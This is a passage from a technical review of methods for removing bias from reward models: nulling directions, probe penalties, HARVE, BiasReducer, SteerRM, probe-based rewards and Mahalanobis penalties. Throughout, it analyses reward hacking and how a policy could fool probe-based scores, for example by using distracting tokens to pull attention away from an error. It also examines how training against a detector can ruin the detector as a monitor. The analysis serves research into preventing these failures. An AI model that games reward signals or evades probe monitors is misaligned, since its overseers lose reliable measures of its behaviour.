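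The straight-line response is weaker evidence than it looks. If the push is applied at the last activation, a linear head guarantees a straight line for any vector, including a random one. This seems to be roughly what happened. For all six concepts, the slope divided by the cosine similarity between the concept's direction and w is between 2.8 and 3.0, and a push of fixed length just before a linear head would make this ratio constant. Even at an earlier layer, a straight-line response to small pushes would show how the reward reacts near one point, but not where the activations for different degrees of agreement lie.

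The same results suggest that some directions mix features. The directions for confidence and for hedging, which should be nearly opposite, raised the reward by similar amounts (0.77 and 0.71 per unit). They probably share a component unrelated to either concept.

### A test that could separate a curve from overlap

To find a curve, researchers need average activations for several values of one property, as Gurnee and colleagues had for character counts, and they need to hold everything else as constant as possible. For a reward model, they could rewrite the correct solutions to several hundred maths problems at eight lengths, from 50 to 800 words, and average the activations at each length. Sampling noise alone would keep the eight averages from lying exactly on a line, so researchers should compute them separately on two halves of the problems and check that the same bend appears in both.

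They should do this at earlier layers as well as the last. When Nadaf applied the reward head to intermediate activations of the Skywork model, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers, so the last activation may be quite different from the ones that feed into it.

A bend in the averages would show that the feature is curved, but not that the curve causes nulling to fail. To test that, the researchers could null in two stages at the last activation, first removing the direction from short to long, then any other directions in which the eight averages differ. After each stage, they would measure how reward depends on length and how well the model still separates right answers from wrong ones of equal length.

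If curvature is the problem, the first stage should leave a reward that peaks or dips in the middle of the range, and the second stage should flatten it with little loss of accuracy. If overlap is the problem, the first stage should flatten the reward but reduce accuracy. If both are problems, the peak or dip should remain after the first stage, and accuracy should drop at the second.

Testing agreement would also require varying whether the user is right. The responses could range from flat contradiction through partial agreement to emphatic endorsement, with one set for when the user is right and another for when the user is wrong. If the averages for the two sets form parallel straight lines, agreement is a straight feature, and the remedy is to use the gap between the lines, which marks whether the user is right. If each set bends, or if the two sets run in different directions, no single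 agreement vector can fit all the responses.

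## Editing reward heads and sparse features to remove bias

With a linear reward head, nulling a direction p in the last activation at strength α has the same effect as changing the head's weights:

w·(h − α(p·h)p) + b = (w − α(w·p)p)·h + b

Developers can therefore compute new weights once and run the reward model as before.

Subtracting a linear probe's score from the reward is also a change of weights, provided that the probe reads the same activation as the head. If the probe's score is u·h + c and λ sets the size of the penalty,

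(w·h + b) − λ(u·h + c) = (w − λu)·h + (b − λc)

Nulling changes the weights by an amount that depends on w·p, so the weights stay the same if the head does not use p. The size of the change under a penalty depends on λ, which the developer picks, and the weights change even if the head did not use u before.

Neither edit changes the kind of function the head computes. On the half circle from the worked example, an edited head can move the reward peak to a different length or flatten it, but can't make it narrower. The equivalence holds only at the last activation. An edit at an earlier layer passes through non-linear steps before it reaches the head, so in general no change to the head's weights reproduces it.

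### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a penalty of this kind before most of the work on editing heads. They replaced the reward R with

R − λS

where S is the score of a linear probe for sycophancy inside the reward model. They fitted and tested the probe on 398 labelled answers: 100 to questions of opinion, 100 about whether a film review was positive, 106 to open-ended questions and 92 comments on poems. For the film reviews, they labelled an answer sycophantic only if it agreed with a user who was wrong. They added these because a probe trained only on opinions would have penalised all agreement, even with plain facts.

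The probe uses activations from layer 16, where it classified 94% of held-out answers correctly. For open-ended text, it averages the activations over the whole answer. This penalty is therefore not a change to the reward head, which uses only the last activation. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt.

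They tested the new reward with best-of-N. OpenChat-3.5, a language model, wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems after a user said they liked or disliked the poem. GPT-4 judged whether the comment with the highest reward was more positive than one written without knowing the user's opinion. They measured sycophancy as how much more often this happened for liked poems than for disliked ones. With UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, this gap widened as N grew under the original reward but narrowed with the penalty. In a smaller test with another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap already narrowed under the original reward, and the penalty made it narrow faster.

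The penalty clearly changed which comments scored highest. But a poem has no correct verdict, so the test couldn't show whether the penalty also reduced correct agreement. Fein and colleagues found such a loss when they nulled an agreement direction. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and maintaining overall performance for later work.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether sycophancy has a single direction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they computed separate difference-of-means directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. In the language model Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two agreement directions are almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine similarity of about 0.99). By layer 25 they are almost at right angles (0.07), though they become somewhat more similar again from layer 30.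 The praise direction stays nearly perpendicular to both. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims and hardly affected the other two behaviours.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports less separation between sycophancy and correct agreement. Its difference-of-means direction captured agreement in general, and steering against it also reduced correct agreement on hard facts, by 30% with neutral prompts and 3% with casual ones. The larger reduction was on neutral prompts, which had produced little of the sycophancy (5%, compared with 93% for casual prompts).

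The layer and the choice of contrasting examples could explain why these results differ. Both papers steered language models. Editing a reward head could penalise false agreement alone only if the two kinds of agreement were distinguishable at the last activation, where Fein and colleagues' probes separated them poorly.

### Learning directions from a reward model's mistakes

In HARVE (June 2026), Liu and colleagues get their directions from pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed response above a good one, rather than from a named trait. They assembled 1,203 pairs, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For these, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good answer to include one flaw, such as an invented court case, while keeping its structure. The flawed answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain many of the mistakes.

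Eight reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. The lowest single result was 21%, from a 3-billion-parameter model on answers with caveats such as "likely" and "generally" removed.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four kinds of professional flaw on which it did worst. They had 18 to 20 training pairs for each kind and kept only the ones that the model had misranked. The average of h_flawed − h_good over these pairs, scaled to length 1, gives one direction per kind of flaw. They then edited the head:

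w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects a vector onto the space that the directions span, so this is nulling with several directions at once.

Keeping only misranked pairs raised the average cosine similarity between these directions and w from −0.05 to 0.24. Some increase was inevitable, because the model misranks a pair exactly when w·(h_flawed − h_good) is positive, so the average of these differences must also have a positive dot product with w. The filter left an average of nine pairs per kind of flaw, and sometimes only three. If the differences were pure noise, spread equally over 4,096 dimensions, averaging nine that passed the filter would give a cosine similarity of about 0.04. So 0.24 is probably more than noise, though real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

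The table shows how often each model scored the good response higher, before and after the edit. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark whose hard split pairs a plainly presented correct response with a more polished incorrect one.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
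| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

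Every α in the table is above 1, so the edited heads penalise responses for moving along these directions, rather than just giving the directions zero weight. In RM-Mistral, the edit reverses the part of w in the edited space and makes it 1.5 times its original size.

The gain on targeted flaws averages 24.0 percentage points in the paper's table but 21.1 in its text. Accuracy on the other flaws rose by 1.0 point on average but fell in three of the eight models, although the text reports a rise in all eight. The RM-Bench gain averages 5.3 points in the table and 2.4 in the text, and about half of the table's gain comes from RM-Mistral. Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test. Some scores fell despite the average gains. GRM-Llama-3.2, for example, fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on RM-Bench's maths questions.

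HARVE's large gain on the flaws it targets is convincing because the test pairs were new, but the evidence that it improves judgement elsewhere is weak. Its advantage over fine-tuning is also less impressive than it looks, because the fine-tuning was light and left several models almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the same flawed pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by about 7 points.

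Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part shared with general style and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact. But a linear head adds its inputs, and accuracy can follow this pattern without any interaction. Suppose a flawed answer gains 1 point over a better answer from its style and 1 from its specific flaw, and loses 0.5 for its lower quality, so it leads by 1.5. Removing either bonus leaves it 0.5 ahead, and the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Removing both puts it 0.5 behind, which corrects the ranking.

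### Choosing how far to move

HARVE gives each reward model one fixed edit. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) prepares edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It then picks the edits that seem most relevant to each new dataset.

The method starts by training a kind of sparse autoencoder on the difference between the preferred and rejected activations in 53,678 pairs. It reserves one coordinate, z, for each attribute. For length, training pushes z to track the difference in word count and to move in the right direction when a rewrite lengthens or shortens an answer. On held-out data, the correlation between the coordinates and their attributes averages 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A correlation of 0.55 means that a coordinate accounts for only about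 30% of the variation in its attribute.

The edit direction C is the covariance between h and z, which records how each coordinate of the activation varies with the attribute. For an attribute that is either present or absent, this would be a multiple of the difference-of-means direction. The new weights are

w_new = w − λ(w·C / C·C)C

This is nulling along C with strength λ. At λ = 1, w_new·C is zero, and so is the covariance between the new reward and z. As with the length probe in the worked example, the reward could still rise and then fall as the attribute increases.

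To set λ, *BiasReducer* tries a fixed list of values and keeps the one that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. When it combines edits, the same limit applies to their total loss of accuracy. Because this rule favours the largest permitted change, users may lose up to two points of ordinary accuracy.

For a new dataset, the method ranks attributes by how strongly the reward varies with z and by how much the edit would change the scores. It needs the responses but not human preference labels. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models, with a fine-tuning method called RRM for comparison.

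| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

These are sizeable gains for a change to one vector, but at least two of the benchmarks are one-sided. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one has at least as much formatting. A reward model that always scored the shorter response higher would get 100%. In RM-Bench's hard split, the better response is always the plainer one. An edit that overcorrects can therefore score higher on these benchmarks than one that removes the bias exactly.

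In one test of edit strength on GRM-8B, a single edit at λ = 1 improved RM-Bench's hard split by 22.8 points, while the λ that the method chose improved it by 9.2. The method presumably rejected the stronger edit because it lowered ordinary accuracy by more than the two-point limit. That limit is important because gains on one-sided benchmarks mean little without it.

The gains also depend on the choice of direction. Replacing C with the direction that the sparse autoencoder uses to reconstruct the same attribute reduced the gains from a single edit from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. A direction that describes an attribute well can evidently work poorly for editing the head.

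The edited RM-Mistral was also used to train two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated these models' responses for quality, from 1 to 10, and for sycophancy.

| Language model | Reward used | Quality | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
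| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Lamparth and colleagues warned that an edit can seem to reduce bias merely because smaller scores weaken training. Weaker training can't fully explain these results, because with the same reward it should leave sycophancy between its starting value and its value under the original reward. In both models, sycophancy fell below its starting value. However, the test covers only one reward model, the one with the largest gain on two of the three benchmarks.

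### Suppressing sparse features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited activations in early layers and left the reward head unchanged. They studied six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one in plain text and one in Markdown, which uses symbols to mark bold text, headings and lists.

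For each sparse feature, Sun and colleagues measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version, and how much this difference varied between pairs. They selected the ten features that best combined a large difference with a consistent one. When the reward model scored a new response, they set these features to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features and passed it to the next layer. They used only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders rebuild the reward models' later activations badly. Even in these layers, rebuilding the activations without suppressing any features changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, depending on the layer.

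On RM-Bench's hard split, average accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. On the easy split, where the correct response has the better formatting, it fell by 5.1 points, from 88.1% to 83.0%. It also fell by 1.0 point where both responses have the same formatting, so the overall gain was less than half a point. The gap between the easy and hard splits is a more useful measure of the bias. It shrank from about 42 points to 30, so the method removed some of the dependence on formatting but left most of it. The main results for HARVE and *BiasReducer* include only the hard split, so they don't show whether those methods also lose accuracy on the easy split.

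Formatting is the only bias that Sun and colleagues tested widely. They also ran a small test of politeness on one Skywork model. Adding polite phrases to the worse responses cut the model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. They didn't test length or agreement with the user.

The selected features don't transfer safely between reward models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features chosen for the Skywork model to the Tulu model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard split but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy split. Overall average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

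The paper argues that sparse features are necessary because a simpler edit reduced average accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That edit subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every activation at each edited layer. Unlike nulling, it subtracts the same amount from plain answers as from Markdown ones. Because each layer adds to a running total, it may also subtract much of the same difference several times. In the Skywork model, accuracy fell to 20.8% on the easy split and rose to 81.5% on the hard split, which looks like a reversed preference for formatting. The comparison shows that this edit subtracts too much, but not that a linear edit of the right size would fail.

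### Several sparse features for one curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve even though each of its features is a straight direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways this can happen. A small, fixed group of features can be active together and span the space that contains the curve. Alternatively, each feature can cover its own section of the curve, with almost no overlap. In the intermediate case, which the paper calls dilution, many features cover sections that partly overlap.

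The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, and found dilution. As they added features to rebuild a curve, the fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Different weekdays activated different features. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat. The character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku overlap in a similar way.

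Suppressing one such feature changes the reward over only part of the range. On the half circle from the worked example, suppose a sparse autoencoder has five features, at 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, and rebuilds each answer's activation from the nearest one or two. The reward is still the second coordinate. If we suppress the feature at 90 degrees, an answer at 45 degrees still scores 0.71, but an answer at 67.5 degrees drops from 0.92 to 0.38, and a medium-length answer at 90 degrees drops from 1 to 0. The reward now has two peaks, with a dip at medium length where its only peak used to be.

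The medium answer's rebuilt activation is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which no real answer produces. An autoencoder can produce any positive combination of its features, including many that no text would produce, although Sun and colleagues write that rebuilding keeps an edited activation within the autoencoder's "learned manifold". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that pushing activations off the curve explains why steering with single features is often unreliable, though it doesn't measure this.

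Sparse features therefore don't avoid the problem of curvature unless researchers edit all the features that cover a curve together. Finding such a group is difficult because its features needn't point in similar directions. For colours, days and temperatures, the researchers identified the groups more reliably from which features were active together than from their directions. They describe this as a workaround, because some features respond to several unrelated things.

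Sun and colleagues' selection rule would probably miss part of such a group. For example, a feature that responds only to answers of 200 to 300 words would be strongly active in some pairs and inactive in others, so it would fail the requirement for a steady difference. Markdown is an easier case because the selected features mostly detect particular symbols, which are either present or absent.

None of the three methods tests for curvature. HARVE and SteerRM compare only two versions of each answer, so they have no intermediate values that could reveal a bend. *BiasReducer* comes closest. It checks that lengthening and shortening an answer change its length coordinate by similar amounts in opposite directions, but a curved feature can pass that check. On the half circle, moving a medium answer 30 degrees either way changes the first coordinate by 0.5, with opposite signs. The second coordinate,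 which determines the reward, falls by 0.13 both times.

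## Optimising against a score read from activations

Researchers who edited reward models mostly tested the edits on existing responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses and is trained to raise their scores. These responses may differ from the text used to fit and check the score, so a score from a reward head, probe or sparse feature could rank ordinary text well but fail on them.

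### Probes as a reward for factual accuracy

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own factual errors, using probes on the model's activations as the reward. Checking a claim properly takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times during training, so the researchers ran the searches once and trained the probes to predict the verdicts.

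Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations, and looked them up. It found support for 65% of them and judged 23% unsupported. Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, whereas 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

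Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels.

| Probe | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the previous token | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the actual error | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error and adds no new one | 0.88 |

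They also report that the probes are well calibrated, meaning that when a probe gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. These checks used held-out text from Gemma before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the reward probes stay accurate as the policy changes.

During training, whenever the classification probe estimated at least a 70% chance of an error, the policy generated 32 retractions or corrections. The reward for a correction was the correction probe's estimate of the chance that it had succeeded. The reward for a retraction was the retraction probe's estimate, reduced by about a third because retracting is easier. An unmodified copy of Gemma also checked whether each retraction or correction was readable and specific, and those that failed received no reward or a small penalty. Training ran for 360 steps, with 32,768 retractions and corrections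 in each.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% less hallucination on 999 new questions, but the trained model needs the probes to achieve this. Before training, an average answer contained 17.5 unsupported claims. Training alone reduced this to 15.8, a fall of 10%. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it reduced errors in the text that followed, which accounts for another 35 percentage points. The remaining 13 points come from the errors that the insertions resolved, minus the true claims that they wrongly challenged. For this last figure, the model wrote 32 candidates each time and the probes chose among them.

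The original Gemma hallucinated 31% less with the same probes and with insertions, but without reinforcement learning. So a little over half of the improvement didn't require optimising against the probes.

The success rate of the retractions and corrections is a better test of the reward, because Gemini graded them with web search. Before training, Gemma properly retracted or corrected 17% of the errors that the probes had correctly flagged. After training, it did so for 52%, so quality rose with the score. Best-of-N sampling from the untrained model also raised the success rate, from 17% with one sample to 34% with 256, and it was still rising. When Gemma rated its own samples from 1 to 10 instead, success reached only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the policy hallucinate more.

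The probes' scores alone might not have produced the right mix of corrections and retractions. After 60 steps, total success had already reached 53%, but successful corrections had fallen from 4% to 3% and nearly all the gain came from retractions. Prasad and colleagues had anticipated this and added a term that lowers the reward for retractions when they become too common. By step 360, corrections fixed 17% of the flagged errors and retractions resolved 36%.

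Training also exposed a gap in the reward. When the classification probe flags a true claim, the policy should stand by it. The original Gemma did this 37% of the time, but the trained policy did it only 0.1% of the time, because standing by a claim earns no reward. This affected about one true claim per answer. The 58% figure accounts for the loss, but this is still a small case of optimisation moving a policy away from the behaviour the designers wanted. The rules for assigning rewards caused it, not curvature.

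Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If Gemini makes systematic mistakes that the probes learned, the evaluation would count them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely but can't rule out subtler ones.

### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches, at $35 per thousand, would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,818, or roughly a ninetieth as much. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, gives about $2,500 for all 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure.

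Neither figure includes the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. To produce these labels, Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 retractions and corrections. Assuming one search per request at the same price, the labelling would cost about $58,000. Including this cost, the saving on a single run would be closer to a factor of six, although later runs could reuse the probes.

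Training moved eight of the ten benchmark scores by less than one percentage point and raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by one point. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, too large a drop to be sampling noise on a test with about 14,000 questions. The benchmark set-up was crude. It scored the original Gemma at 23.3% on a mathematics test where Google had reported 83.8%, so it could easily have missed a loss of ability.

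The policy's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. The trained model's answers won 50.9% of about 1,000 comparisons judged by Gemini. With insertions, though, about 3% of answers broke down. In one, the model correctly fixed a detail of a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then wrote that it had never heard of the case and kept retracting its statements.

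### A frozen model and attention over tokens

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing how it represents a false claim internally.

This puts the probes in the same position as an ordinary reward model, with the same weakness. If a bad correction produces the same activations in the frozen Gemma as a good one, the policy can learn to write corrections like it. In one example from the paper, a failed correction scored 0.785.

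The second choice is that the reward probes combine the activations of all the tokens in the retraction or correction. In simplified form, one part of such a probe computes

score = u·(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …), where a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (e^(q·h₁) + e^(q·h₂) + …)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and u and q are fitted vectors. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and u maps the weighted average to a score. The score isn't a linear function of the activations because the weights also depend on them. With only one token, the weight is 1 and the probe is linear apart from a rescaling step, so it has much the same limits as a reward head reading a curve.

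Attention stops a policy from easily hiding an error by adding a few harmless words. Suppose an error shows up at one token out of 50, with q·h = 4 there and 0 elsewhere. A plain average would give that token 2% of the weight, but attention gives it 53%. However, the policy might find a word that draws attention away from the error. One extra token with q·h = 8 would take 97% of the weight and leave the error with 2%. The string "@@" distracted the counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a similar way. Prasad and colleagues don't report anything like this in their policy.

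These probes also output a probability, capped at 0.95, whereas a linear reward head's score has no maximum. The cap limits how much the policy can gain from an extreme activation, but a high score can still be wrong.

Critics of training against a detector usually object that the policy learns to satisfy the detector without changing its behaviour, which also ruins the detector as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues reply that the frozen copy and the readability checks reduce this risk, and that in this case the behaviour was easier to learn than evading the detector. They accept that further optimisation could change this.

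Their measurements support part of the reply. After training, they used the reward probes to choose among the policy's samples, once with the frozen model's activations and once with the policy's own. The chosen samples succeeded about 55% of the time in both cases. The classification probe, which wasn't part of the reward, caught 61% of unsupported claims after training, compared with 62% before.

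Goodfire draws a stronger conclusion, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment didn't compare the two, because the policy got no reward for changing its representations. It shows that after 360 steps of training on text, the representations were still readable and the policy hadn't learned to produce text that made the probes give wrong scores.

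In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that reads the policy's changing activations along with its text, and they update the reward model's final layers at every step. They argue that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Their method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and by 6.3% on a summarisation task.

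These gains show that reading the policy's own activations needn't ruin training. But each update treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one, so it adds no new human judgement and could reinforce an existing error. A win rate also doesn't measure whether the policy's activations drifted towards whatever scores well.

### A robot whose score rose without more success

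*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robot control, found a score that was easy to raise, but raising it didn't help. The study used Octo-Base, a model that generates short sequences of robot actions, in the simulator SimplerEnv. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Octo's activations and found features that tracked the task and its stages. In a small pilot, these features were also associated with success.

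They then used these features as a reward, without training Octo. A separate program picked the action sequence with the highest feature score from several candidates, much as best-of-N picks a response. The chosen sequences scored far higher than randomly chosen ones. The table shows how many of four test episodes succeeded.

| How the robot chose its actions | Successes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal procedure | 4 of 4 |
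| The researchers' own sampler, without the feature reward | 3 of 4 |
| Highest score on the chosen features | 1 of 4 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 of 4 |
| Random choice | 1 of 4 |

Choosing by the feature reward gave a much higher score but no more successes than random choice, so the fall from four successes to one doesn't show that the feature reward did harm. With four episodes, even the lack of improvement is uncertain. If choosing by the features had a true success rate of 50%, it would produce one success or none 31% of the time.

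The result still shows why a feature's association with success in ordinary runs isn't enough to justify rewarding it. The feature may be active during successful runs because it tracks how far the robot has got, and choosing actions that activate it may not bring the robot closer to finishing. Prasad and colleagues trained their correction probe on about 489,000 graded corrections, most of them failures, so the training data included many examples of the difference the probe was supposed to reward. That could explain why their score was more useful, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

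### Penalising unusual responses

Another approach is to keep the policy away from responses whose scores may be unreliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a code of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training favours codes that predict human preferences and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve, which encourages the model to discard irrelevant details. A small non-linear network then turns the code into a score, so InfoRM doesn't have a linear reward head.

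They collected the codes of responses from the language model before reinforcement learning and computed their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. To compare a new code s with these, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the original codes vary along it:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

During reinforcement learning, they replaced the reward r with r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They recommend γ = 0.1.

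GPT-4 was used to find reward hacking by marking responses from the trained policies that were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the marked responses were much further from the original responses than the policies' other responses were. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity didn't separate the two groups in the test that compared the three measures.

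With no penalty on either, policies trained with InfoRM won 41% to 76% of GPT-4's comparisons against policies trained with a standard reward model and lost 6% to 20%, on prompts that tested helpfulness or harmlessness. The next table compares InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM with no penalty and InfoRM with the usual penalty for changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses for the distance penalty, and the rest were ties.

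| Language model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | Usual penalty, helpful | Usual penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

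The distance penalty helps most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking, but it is only slightly better than the usual penalty there. It beats the usual penalty by a large margin on helpfulness prompts, where there was little hacking left to prevent. Miao and colleagues think the usual penalty restricts the policy too much on helpfulness prompts, and the results fit that explanation.

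They also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. Suppose the reward head is linear, and the true weights differ from the learned weights w by an unknown vector Δ. The preference data determine the weights well in directions where activations vary a lot and poorly elsewhere, which they express as ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B for some constant B. If we measure activations from their average, the lowest reward consistent with the data is

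w·h − √B·√(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

So subtracting the Mahalanobis distance amounts to assuming the worst-case weights. This argument doesn't require the activations to lie on a manifold, but it does assume a linear head, which InfoRM lacks. The experiments also don't extend to standard reward models. In the standard model that Miao and colleagues examined, outlying activations didn't reliably correspond to hacking.

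### Mahalanobis distance on a circle

A circle shows what this distance can and can't detect when a feature is curved. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their average is the centre, (0, 0). Each coordinate has a variance of ½ and the two are uncorrelated, so Σ⁻¹ multiplies by 2 and

D(s) = √2·|s|

| Point | On the circle? | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| Any point at radius 1 | Yes | 1.41 |
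| A point at radius 2 | No | 2.83 |
| A point at radius ½ | No | 0.71 |
| The centre | No | 0 |

The measure flags points far outside the circle but rates the empty centre as the most normal point. A penalty based on it would push the policy's activations towards that centre.

With a linear head, the empty space inside a curved manifold isn't very dangerous, because an average of real activations never scores higher than the best of them. A non-linear scorer such as InfoRM's has no such limit, so the centre could get any score.

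The penalty doesn't always stop movement outward either. If w = (0, 1), the point at radius R in that direction has a reward of R and a distance of 1.41R, so the penalised reward is R·(1 − 1.41γ). This grows without limit unless γ is at least 0.71, which is the standard deviation of the reward around the circle. For any linear head, preventing this growth requires γ to be at least the standard deviation of the rewards for the original responses.

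A change in one curved feature is even harder to detect among many dimensions. For a code of 128 numbers, D² averages 128 over the original responses. Suppose two of those dimensions contain our circle and are uncorrelated with the rest. Moving an average response to the circle's centre lowers its D² from 128 to 126, while the D² of ordinary responses typically varies by about 16 if they follow a bell curve. Miao and colleagues also count a response as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under a bell curve (here, a D² above about 168). An average response would have to move to 4.6 times the circle's radius from the centre to reach that threshold through this feature alone.

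### Leaving the curve or only the usual range

A response can have a large Mahalanobis distance from the average and still lie on the curve. In the worked example of a reward head reading length, suppose the original responses run only from very short to medium, which covers a quarter of the circle. None of them is more than 2.8 from the average. A very long answer, at (−1, 0), is about 18 away, although it lies on the same curve. The measure can therefore catch overrated long answers that a detector looking for activations off the curve would miss, because such answers are rare among the original responses.

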